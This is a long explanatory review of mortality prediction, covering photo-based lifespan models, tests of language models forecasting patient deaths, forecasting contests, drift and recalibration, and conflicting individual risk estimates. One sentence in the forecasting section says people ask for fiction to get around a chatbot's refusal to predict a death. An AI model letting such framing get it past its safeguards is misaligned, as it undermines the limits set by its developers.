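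A large vision model, DINOv2, converted each picture into a list of numbers, which a small network used to estimate the expected years remaining, $\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\sigma$, for the uncertainty of that estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error should be about $0.8\sigma$, so the researchers could compare this predicted error with the actual error. In groups of similar cases, the two differed by only 0.62 years on average.

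The baseline used US death rates for 2000 to 2010 to calculate life expectancy at each person's age when the photograph was taken. It was wrong by 7.80 years on average, and the photograph model by 4.79. In the full collection of 24,167 people, which includes many older and lower-quality pictures, the average error was 8.62 years for the baseline and 7.48 for the model.

The three-year improvement overstates how much faces reveal about lifespan, because the test was unfair to the life table. The collection included only people who had died by 2022. Someone photographed at 65 in 2012 could be included only if they died within ten years, as about one in six Americans of that age do. A life table correctly gives 65-year-olds an average of nearly 20 more years, which is far too long for the people in this group.

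The photograph model was trained on people selected in the same way, so it could learn that remaining lifespans in this collection are short. They averaged 11.6 years, with a standard deviation of 11.9. For a distribution of roughly that shape, predicting the same well-chosen number for everyone would give an average error of about 8 years. The life table's average error was 7.80 years, which is hardly better and suggests that the selection had removed most of the table's usual advantage.

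The picture can also reveal its date. Sharp digital photographs are mostly recent, and a recent photograph of a person who had died by 2022 implies a short remaining life, whatever the face looks like. Kenneweg and colleagues acknowledge that good pictures are more common for people who died recently and that this made the task easier. The model's lead over the life table was 39% in the sharp photographs and 13% in the full collection. Part of the lead may therefore come from the date, although sharper pictures also show more of the face. A regression on age and the year of the photograph, trained on the same people, would separate the two explanations.

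The photograph model's errors also differ from those of the hospital models. Its average error was smallest, 2.8 years, for people who had 6 to 12 years left, which is close to the average for the whole collection. The average error was 4.0 years for people who died within six years of the photograph, and in that group the model did worst on those who died within two. Some of these deaths may have been accidents, which a portrait could not predict.

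## Forecasts of death by general-purpose language models

The hospital and photograph models learned from thousands of patients whose outcomes the researchers knew. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, needs no such training, so anyone can paste in a discharge summary or a date of birth and ask for the risk of death. Researchers have tested these models mostly on patients' records and much less on healthy people. There seem to be no published tests of how well they forecast the deaths of named public figures, and the closest evidence comes from general forecasting contests.

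### Risk estimates from patient records

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the discharge summaries of patients with any of 11 types of cancer and asked whether each would die within 90 days. Their risk score was the probability the model assigned to the answer meaning death. The test set had 5,666 records, and 16% of the patients died.

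The model ranked patients about as well as regressions that the researchers had trained on 264 to 1,733 labelled records for each cancer. But its yes-or-no predictions depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | AUC | Share predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Reworded question | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Reworded, with five random patients as examples | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
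| Reworded, with five similar patients as examples | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Reworded, with a cut-off fitted to other patients | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |
| Predicting survival for everyone | 0.5 | 0% | 83.6% |

An earlier study had found that showing the model similar patients and their outcomes improved its predictions. In this test, similar patients helped no more than random ones, and both made the model rank patients less well. Accuracy rose only because the examples made the model predict death less often, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy further. A larger version, Qwen3-32B, ranked patients slightly better (0.871) and also did worse with examples.

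The model's probabilities were much worse than its ranking. Giving each patient the average death rate for their type of cancer would produce a Brier score of about 0.132. The model scored 0.227 with the reworded question and 0.144 when given similar patients as examples, about 72% and 9% worse than that baseline.

Zhan and colleagues did not include a life table, but giving every patient the table's 90-day risk for a 65-year-old, about 0.3%, would have scored about 0.16. That risk is about fifty times too low, yet using it would still have scored better than the model did on the reworded question, because survivors outnumbered deaths five to one and the model overstated the risk for many survivors.

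Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, found the same fault in a commercial model. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant, through the ChatGPT website, 18 measurements for each of 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage. The measurements included pupil reactions and coma scores but not age. The model had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87 across four prompts, compared with 0.913 for an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients.

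With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT gave about 237 of the 435 patients a risk of death of at least 50%. Only 86 of the 435 died, 83 of them from this higher-risk group. The cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 16% for XGBoost and between 74% and 88% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt, so a patient given a 70% risk by ChatGPT would be classed as a survivor.

Two of the four prompts included examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died. Adding the examples alone lowered specificity from 56% to 38%, which fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that the model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, specificity was 67%.

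Older GPT models also overstated risk. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026), a GPT model given hospital notes correctly identified about 94% of the patients who died but only about 22% of those who survived. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.89 for death within 90 days of a stroke, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two models trained for that purpose. The difference between GPT-4 and the second model could be due to chance. GPT-4's average risk estimate was 55.1% for patients who died and 31.5% for survivors.

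Those two averages allow a rough check on calibration. If the predictions were calibrated, the gap between the averages would equal the skill, here 23.6%, and the survivors' average would equal $\pi(1 - \text{skill})$, where $\pi$ is the share of patients who died. Solving for $\pi$ gives 41%, which would be a very high 90-day death rate for ischaemic stroke. Unless about that many died, GPT-4's predicted risks were too high on the whole, even though it ranked patients well.

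The errors do not always go in that direction. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of heart-failure patients, one setup of a Qwen model predicted death for everyone, and a Mistral model given only structured data predicted survival for everyone. In *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave conflicting answers in 18% to 30% of cases when asked three times whether each patient would survive to discharge after brain surgery.

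### Newer models and trained competitors

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, concluded that locally trained models predicted better than large language models. A year later, *ClinicRealm* challenged that view after testing newer models, including ones that reason before answering. Both conclusions can be right, because results vary widely between language models. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B, without additional training, had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.63 on four hospital tasks, which is close to guessing. A Mistral model trained on hospital records reached an AUC of 0.887 for predicting death in intensive care.

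The model in *MedJev* (2026) predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.926 without training on that task. The next-best method's AUC was 0.023 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. XGBoost was clearly better at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit. Admission depends on local practice, which a general model cannot account for, whereas the signs that a patient is dying are much the same everywhere.

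A good result at one hospital may not carry over to others. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025), Qwen3-32B predicted in-hospital deaths better than every trained model on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, but did poorly on the other datasets, which tested other outcomes. The difference may therefore be due to the task as much as the hospital. Zhan and colleagues and several of the other studies also used MIMIC-IV, so much of this evidence comes from the same hospital.

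Another approach is to have a model return probabilities instead of text. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that uses a decision model to assign a probability to every option at each step, including the choice of which records to look up. It predicted deaths among emergency patients as well as three intensive-care clinicians, using about half the records the clinicians had. In intensive care, its predictions after 12 hours were at least as good as those of three severity scores calculated at 24 hours. At a second hospital system, Stanford, its AUC was 0.81 for 555 patients with a blocked lung artery and 0.77 for 78 with pneumonia.

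Clinicians who can consider the whole record are a stricter baseline than an early warning score. But the comparison included only three clinicians, and matching their ranking does not show that the system's risk estimates are accurate.

### Years left to live

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with one of five types of cancer would live. They turned each patient's data, taken from two American datasets, into a short written description. For comparison, they trained random survival forests, a version of random forests for survival times, on the same information.

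The language model's errors in years were often close to the forest's. For lung cancer in one dataset, the average error was 2.35 years for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2.16 for the forest, after an adjustment for patients who were still alive when the data ended. GPT-5.6-Sol had a smaller error than the forest for prostate cancer in the same dataset (5.52 years against 6.58) and a larger one for colorectal cancer in the other dataset (7.71 against 6.54).

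GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients by risk less accurately than the forest did for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer, where its error in years was lower than the forest's, it put the patient who died sooner at higher risk in 75% of pairs, compared with 82% for the forest. A model can get a small average error by predicting roughly the typical survival time for each cancer, even if it can't identify which patients will die first. A life table can likewise be accurate on average for a whole population without showing who will die first.

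GPT-5.6-Sol's predicted survival curves failed a calibration test in most groups and underestimated survival more over longer periods. A patient who relies on such an estimate may therefore expect a shorter life than is likely, especially if their prognosis is good. The model's answers were much more consistent than GPT-4's, and its predictions for a typical patient varied by only about 0.23 years across three runs of the test.

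The study includes no life table, but it shows how little demographic details contribute. With those details alone, the forest's average error for lung cancer in the first dataset was 3.34 years, compared with 2.17 with all the data. That forest was trained on cancer patients, so its predictions already reflected their shorter survival, and a national life table would have done far worse.

### Age and lifespan from a check-up

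There is much less evidence for healthy people. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to work out a person's age group from check-up results such as cholesterol, kidney function and body mass index. The model is also instructed to flag uncertainty when a result fits more than one age group. For example, a raised marker of inflammation can occur in both middle-aged and elderly people.

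A wrong age would distort a forecast of death, since the yearly risk roughly doubles with every eight years of age. The prompt also covers whether the person has survived. If the data contain no follow-up dates or death certificate, the prompt instructs the model to answer that it cannot determine this, so a model that complies makes no forecast.

An estimate of biological age is useful if it predicts who dies earlier among people of the same real age. A perfect guess of real age would add little, since it would only let a model look up the right row of a life table. *TGAge* (2026) cites a *Nature Medicine* study of language-model estimates of biological age in large populations. *TGAge* itself describes a different kind of aging clock, for residents of assisted living facilities, which combines the Gompertz law with a model pretrained on tables of data.

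No published test seems to compare a chatbot's lifespan estimates for healthy people with life-table estimates for the same people. LifeSentence, a language model tuned on German survey histories, comes closest to forecasting a whole life, but it does not give calibrated probabilities.

Rounding would also be a problem for such a test. Kuo and colleagues had ChatGPT give risks as probabilities to two decimal places, which is precise enough when one patient in five dies. A healthy 52-year-old has a 0.45% yearly risk of dying, so the nearest possible answers would be zero and 1%, which is more than twice the correct figure.

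### Whether a named public figure will die by a given date

To forecast whether a particular former president will die this year, the obvious baseline is the life table's risk of death for that person's age and sex. A language model could improve on this baseline by finding news of an illness, or do worse by treating every reported hospital visit as a sign of approaching death.

Past deaths are an unreliable test of a language model's forecasts, because the model may have read the obituaries during training. ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasters, avoids this problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its dataset questions come from templates applied to data series, such as whether the number of protests in a country will rise (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Superforecasters,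 people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, clearly beat the best language model in the first test in 2024.

Superforecasters' lead over AI systems has nearly or entirely disappeared. In spring 2026, they were still ahead by 0.017 on the Brier scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news.

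The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters objected to this. One of them also pointed out that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

A separate contest avoids the old baseline by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

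These results make it plausible that a good AI system could forecast deaths of public figures about as well as an expert. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how this skill declines on less familiar kinds of questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) included only 31 health questions, and the example it gives is about influenza samples in the population, not one person's health.

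Lu also found that OpenAI's o3 model forecast better when asked directly for a probability (Brier score 0.135) than when asked to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discussed the outcome (0.199). People sometimes ask for fiction to get around a chatbot's refusal. This may work when a chatbot refuses to predict someone's death, but the forecast will probably be worse.

ForecastBench also shows how hard it is to beat a simple baseline. *The copier line* compares 527 sets of forecasts, from AI systems and people, with a baseline that repeats the market price the forecasters were shown. Of these sets, 442 were significantly worse than the baseline. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were significantly better by an ordinary statistical test, and neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For questions about deaths, the equivalent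 baseline is the life table's probability.

### How many deaths it takes to compare two forecasters

Suppose an 82-year-old has a 6% risk of dying within a year, close to the average for that age in the 2024 US table. If the person survives the year, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.0036 and one who said 15% gets 0.0225. But a forecaster who said 0% would get a perfect score of 0, so one outcome is weak evidence of who estimated the risk best.

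Over many people with the same true risk $q$, the expected Brier score from always answering $p$ is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the exact risk, here 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The second term is the penalty for a wrong answer, here (0.15 − 0.06)² = 0.0081. Always answering 15% therefore scores 0.0645, compared with 0.0564 for the correct answer.

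The difference between the two scores on a single question varies far more than its average of 0.0081. If the person survives, the 6% answer wins by 0.0189, and if the person dies, the 15% answer wins by 0.1611. The standard deviation of this difference is $2|p-q|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or 0.043. For the average difference to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 95% level, the number of independent questions must be

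$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 4\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

| Wrong answer | Expected Brier score | Questions needed to reach the 95% level | Questions for an 80% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.0573 | about 960 | about 1,970 |
| 15% | 0.0645 | about 107 | about 220 |
| 30% | 0.1140 | about 15 | about 31 |

With 107 questions, the chance of a significant result is only about even, because the gap in any particular sample may be smaller than average. The last column is needed for this reason. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes a similar calculation for prediction markets and finds that it takes about 350 questions to detect a Brier advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability.

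Small sets of people can therefore identify a forecaster who says 30% or 50% when the true risk is 6%, the kind of error ChatGPT made with the brain-haemorrhage patients, but they cannot separate reasonable forecasters. With 20 people, the forecaster who says 15% beats the one who correctly says 6% whenever three or more die, which happens about one time in nine. A forecaster who says 9% does so whenever two or more die, about one time in three.

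A forecaster could also beat the life table by distinguishing between people of the same age. Suppose half of 82-year-olds have a 3% risk of death and half have a 9% risk, and a model correctly identifies who is in each group, while the table gives everyone 6%. The distinction would be valuable because one group's risk is three times the other's. But the model's average advantage would be only 0.0009, and showing it would take about 950 questions, or slightly more than twice that for an 80% chance of success.

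Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs FutureEval, reports that the spring 2026 round had 297 scored questions on all subjects, and that professionals answered 99 of them. Even if all 99 had been about whether an 82-year-old would die, they would have been too few to reliably show whether forecasts of 6% or 15% were more accurate.

The questions also have to be independent. Each dataset question in ForecastBench covers eight periods, from 7 days to 10 years, but eight forecasts about one person's death would all depend on a single life. A severe influenza season would raise the risk of death for all the old people in the sample at once. Comparing AI systems with a life table for public figures would therefore require a list of perhaps 2,000 old people, drawn up in advance, with forecasts from both for each person.

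Raw Brier scores from different question sets can't replace such a test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI at the time. Someone who knew every 82-year-old's exact risk of death would score 0.056, because their deaths are less predictable than many of the events on prediction markets.

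### Language models that operate actuarial software

A language model can also help with a mortality forecast without estimating any risk itself. *Design a Reliable LLM-Integrated Interface for Mortality Forecasting* (Nguyen, 2026) uses one to translate plain-English requests into settings, such as country, sex, ages and years, for CoMoMo, an existing package for forecasting death rates. Other software checks the settings and CoMoMo does all the calculations, so the same settings always produce the same forecast.

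CoMoMo combines several standard actuarial models. The best known is the Lee–Carter model, which describes the death rate $m$ at age $x$ in year $t$ as

$$\ln m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t$$

where $a_x$ is the usual level at that age, $k_t$ is an overall trend that changes from year to year and $b_x$ is how strongly that age responds to the trend. Forecasting means extending $k_t$ into the future. In Nguyen's test on men aged 50 to 89 in England and Wales, combinations of models had lower errors than single models over nearly all forecast periods.

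This design prevents a chatbot from inventing a death rate, but the chatbot can still choose the wrong settings. Choosing women instead of men at age 52 would lower the yearly risk of death in the 2024 US table from 0.57% to 0.34%, and the result would look just as authoritative. Users can catch this error by checking the settings, which the program saves. Nguyen judges the language model by whether its settings are valid and the program finishes running, so a valid setting for the wrong country or sex would pass.

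The forecasts are for populations. The program would give the 82-year-old in the example a risk that accounts for future trends, unlike a period life table, but the risk would be the same for everyone of that age and sex in the country. *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (2025) also concerns populations. It tested two general-purpose time-series models, TimesFM and Chronos, on national death rates and found strengths and weaknesses compared with traditional methods.

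## Whether a stated risk holds in other places, in later years and for one person

Researchers usually test a mortality model on people from the same hospital, survey or country as its training data, but users then apply it to later patients, often in other places. When researchers re-test a finished model on such patients, which is called external validation, it often ranks them only a little less accurately, but its stated risks can be far too high or too low. Adjusting the model to local data can correct much of this error for a group. The risk for a single patient is harder to establish, because two models can both be right about groups and still give that patient very different risks.

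### A heart-failure model in England and Boston

TRisk predicts death within three years among people with heart failure. It uses a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures in date order, as life2vec does with job and hospital records. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues trained it on 304,152 patients from 1,063 English general practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from 355 others (*A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, 2026). Its C-index was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for MAGGIC-EHR, their adaptation of a standard heart-failure score.

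They also drew calibration curves, which plot the share of patients who died against the stated risk. Both models' curves ran close to the diagonal that marks perfect agreement. A national life table would have predicted too few deaths. About 44% of these patients, whose median age was 79, died within four years, compared with 20% of 80-year-olds in the 2024 US table.

The test practices were in the same country and database as the training practices, so this was a fairly easy test. A harder one used 21,767 heart-failure patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The researchers set aside 40% of them for adapting the model and tested three versions on the rest. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) released a preprint under the same title, and its supplement gives each version's calibration error. This is the average gap between a patient's stated risk and the death rate among patients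 with that stated risk, as read off a smoothed curve.

| Version of TRisk | C-index | Calibration error at 12 months | Calibration error at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in England, used unchanged | about 0.76 | 31 points | 17 points |
| Trained only on Boston patients | about 0.5 | 9 points | 7 points |
| Trained in England, then tuned on Boston patients | 0.802 | 5 points | 5 points |

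The English version of TRisk, used unchanged in Boston, still ranked patients there better than MAGGIC-EHR ranked patients in England, but its one-year risks were wrong by 31 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points in England. The published article describes TRisk as well calibrated in both countries, but in Boston only the version tuned on 8,707 local patients was well calibrated.

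The version trained only in Boston had too few patients and ranked people no better than chance. But it was much better calibrated than the English model, just as a life table can be well calibrated for people of the same age without ranking them.

Even the good English calibration depends on how the researchers picked their patients. They chose one random date between each person's diagnosis and the end of their follow-up, which for many was death, and predicted the risk of death from that date. Someone who lived for a month after diagnosis therefore counts as much as someone who lived for ten years, although the long survivor is far more likely to be on a clinic's list on any given day. The stated risks would probably be too high for a clinic's current patients.

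### Drift through the pandemic

A model can also lose accuracy in the place where it was developed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to estimate the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. For *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the version trained on 2016 records to more than five million veterans each year and compared its estimates with what happened.

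The AUC stayed stable, but by December 2020 the algorithm was predicting about a quarter more events than occurred. The average stated risk was 3.7% in both December 2016 and December 2020, but the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The errors were concentrated among the veterans at highest risk. Among the top 10% by risk, whom several of the agency's programmes treat as high-risk, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

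Nearly all of this drift came with the pandemic. People avoided hospitals in 2020, and Kolla and colleagues suggest quarantine measures as one reason the outcome became rarer. Avoiding hospital during a lockdown does not make a veteran healthier, so some of the apparent error comes from counting hospital stays together with deaths.

Death alone is a cleaner outcome, and calibration drifted there too. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* reports a test on 1,618 patients in Barcelona over three waves:

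| Wave | Patients | AUC | Average stated risk of death within 45 days | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,071 | 0.837 | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 181 | 0.825 | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 366 | 0.789 | 23.5% | 19.4% |

The fall in AUC could be due to chance, but the change in calibration is unlikely to be (p = 0.016). Mortality hardly changed, while the predicted risk rose by five percentage points. In the third wave, assigning every patient a 20% risk would have been closer to the truth on average than the model's predictions, but it would not have distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

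When deaths are rare, a model can get worse in other ways that the AUC doesn't show. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* covers surgical patients, about 1% of whom died in hospital. The AUC of its XGBoost models barely changed in the first wave, but the trade-off between identifying patients who would die and avoiding false alarms became much worse.

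A model's predictions can change when patients' records change, even if the patients themselves do not. According to *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), an algorithm that helps doctors decide whom to approach about end-of-life planning identified far fewer high-risk patients during the pandemic, though its calibration and discrimination did not markedly decline. Patients had fewer blood tests, which may have contributed, since a missing result can lower a patient's predicted risk.

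Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found similar effects in a model that predicts death within two weeks at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, staff changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Models built at teaching hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models built at community hospitals did not work at teaching hospitals. The researchers built a monitor that compares recent records with the training data, so staff can detect a problem without waiting for deaths. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

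A model can stay calibrated in later years without adjustment, as did the lung-cancer model in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, which used only information from the time of diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.840, and 1.9% of patients in the lowest tenth of stated risk died within a year, compared with 81.8% in the highest tenth. The stage of a cancer at diagnosis predicts death in much the same way from year to year, whereas the number of clinic visits or blood tests depends on how hospitals are running.

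### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration adjusts a model's output to local results without rebuilding the model. If $p$ is the stated risk, the corrected risk $p'$ follows from

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where local deaths determine the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, nothing changes. The intercept raises or lowers everyone's log odds by the same amount, which corrects a model whose risks are too high or too low on average. Actuaries make nearly the same repair when they multiply a life table by the ratio of actual to expected deaths.

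The slope corrects the spread of the predicted risks, and a slope below 1 means that the original risks were too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the event, and a risk near zero for a group in which 25% do. Models tend to have this fault when they were developed with too little data, because they then fit chance patterns in the training sample as if they were real differences between people.

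*Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* is a second external validation with calibration curves, and its model is simple enough to recalibrate by hand. The model predicts death within 28 days of septic shock, a severe infection with a collapse in blood pressure. It uses only the ratio of lactate (a marker of oxygen shortage) to diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings). If $x$ is 100 times that ratio, the log odds of death are $-2.365 + 0.172x$.

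The researchers built the model on 320 patients. When they tested it on 962 others, the calibration intercept was −0.335 and the slope 0.830. Treating both numbers as one fitted line gives these corrections:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | Stated risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 60 | 34% | 30% |
| 12 | 40 | 94% | 88% |

The original model overstated the risk for the sicker patients. Its slope could differ from 1 by chance (95% interval 0.59 to 1.11), but its intercept could not plausibly be zero. The Brier score was slightly better in the new patients than in the original ones (0.165 against 0.173), so a reader who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. The researchers advise hospitals to use the original formula only to rank patients until they have recalibrated it.

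Adjusting the intercept alone may not be enough. In *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients*, a Dutch hospital re-tested a formula for predicting pneumonia after serious injury. The formula predicted an average risk of 6.4%, but 10.6% of patients developed pneumonia. Changing the intercept corrects the average but leaves the slope at 0.61. With that slope and an intercept of zero, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 79%, and a predicted risk of 2% to about 9%.

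Recalibration worked better for QCOVID, a British model of the risk of catching and dying from Covid-19. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* reports good calibration up to the end of April 2020. In May and June, the predicted death risks were wrong for people at high risk, and recalibration brought them closer to the observed rates.

Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients as long as $b$ is positive, so the AUC stays the same. The list of veterans in the top 10% also stays the same, so recalibrating CAN would correct its percentages without removing any false alarms. A model that ranks patients badly in a new setting needs retraining, as TRisk did in Boston.

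To recalibrate a model, a hospital also needs data on deaths among its own patients. With 100 deaths, chance alone leaves the average risk uncertain by about 20% either way, and with 25 deaths by about 40%. A later change in treatment or record-keeping can make the model inaccurate again.

For an individual, the most important limit of recalibration is that it gives the same corrected risk to everyone with the same stated risk. If a model gives a 10% risk to two equally large groups whose real rates are 5% and 15%, the errors cancel. The calibration curve then shows no error at 10%, and recalibration leaves both groups with the wrong risk.

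### One person, many groups

One person's death or survival cannot disprove a stated 10% risk of death, because each person dies only once. Researchers can check the risk only by grouping that person with others, and the result depends on the group they choose.

In the 2024 life table, the yearly risk of death is 0.45% for all 52-year-old Americans and 0.57% for men of that age. People with group life insurance die at rates 30% to 40% below the population's, which would put a 52-year-old man insured through his job at about 0.37%. He belongs to all three groups, and all three death rates are correct.

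Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1866 that any individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series of observations, rejected the idea that a single person has a probability of death.

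Each detail used to define the group makes it more like the man but also smaller, until he is the only member. A smaller group has a less certain death rate. At a yearly risk of 0.45%, it takes about 22,000 people to produce 100 deaths in a year, and no country has 22,000 men of 52 with the same job, blood pressure, medical history and parents' ages at death.

### Two good models, 5% and 20%

Suppose 10,000 patients have the same illness. Half have an abnormal blood test and half have an abnormal scan, and the two findings are unrelated. Each finding multiplies the risk of death within a year by four. One hospital's model uses only the blood test, and another's uses only the scan.

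| Findings | Patients | Deaths | Share who died | Blood-test model | Scan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both abnormal | 2,500 | 800 | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the blood test abnormal | 2,500 | 200 | 8% | 20% | 5% |
| Only the scan abnormal | 2,500 | 200 | 8% | 5% | 20% |
| Both normal | 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The blood-test model assigns a 20% risk of death to 5,000 people, of whom 1,000 die, and a 5% risk to the other 5,000, of whom 250 die. It is perfectly calibrated, and by symmetry so is the scan model. Both have an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.104, which is 5% lower than if everyone were given the average risk of 12.5%. The standard scores therefore give no reason to prefer either model.

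A patient with an abnormal blood test and a normal scan is given a 20% risk at one hospital and 5% at the other. Half of all patients have one normal and one abnormal result, and so get conflicting forecasts. The average of the two forecasts, 12.5%, is also wrong, because 8% of such patients die. A model that used both findings would give 8%, with an AUC of 0.76 and a skill of 12%.

Even 8% is only the rate for people with those two findings. If a genetic test split them into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 14% risk, the patient's figure would change again, but 8% would still be correct for anyone who had not seen the genetic result.

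### How far real models differ

Stern describes a 1995 mortality study by Lemeshow and colleagues that closely matches this example. They applied two intensive-care models to 11,320 patients: APACHE II and MPM II, which estimates risk from measurements at 24 hours. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average risks differed by only one percentage point. But the two risks differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, and they share only three: coma, creatinine and blood oxygen.

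Lemeshow's team concluded that such models were suitable for comparing hospitals or sorting patients in trials, but not for deciding one patient's care. Stern collects other results consistent with this. Four models of death after a heart attack agreed poorly on individuals among 40,830 patients, and the scores of four models correlated at only 0.60 to 0.72 in 868 heart-bypass patients.

Two models that use the same predictors can also differ because they were developed on different patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this with bootstrapping, which imitates a new study by drawing a sample at random, with repeats, from the original patients. They rebuilt an eight-predictor model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on hundreds of these samples and recorded how each person's predicted risk changed.

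When the models were built on all 40,830 patients, a person with a 20% risk in the original model had a risk of about 15% to 25% in the others. When they were built on only 500 patients, of whom 35 died, a 20% risk in the original model ranged from about 0 to 80% in the others. Yet the AUC of the models built on 500 patients stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the samples, because errors for individuals mostly cancel out in the AUC.

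Random choices in training can also change the prediction for one person. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks to diagnose medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Nearly all the networks in a set were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but between 1.2% and 50% of the images received conflicting diagnoses, depending on the task and the type of network. An image counted as conflicting if even one of the 50 networks gave a different diagnosis. The study did not test survival predictions, but the networks that predict survival from face photographs and heart tracings also start from random values.

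Nearly equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it for yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one nearly equally accurate model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if a single one of those models replaced the original. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea to stated risks by measuring how widely each person's risk varies among such models.

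Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can be a mild problem. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed much more often than they would in the worst case. Accuracy itself limits disagreement, because when two yes-or-no predictions conflict, exactly one is wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can therefore conflict on at most 20% of people.

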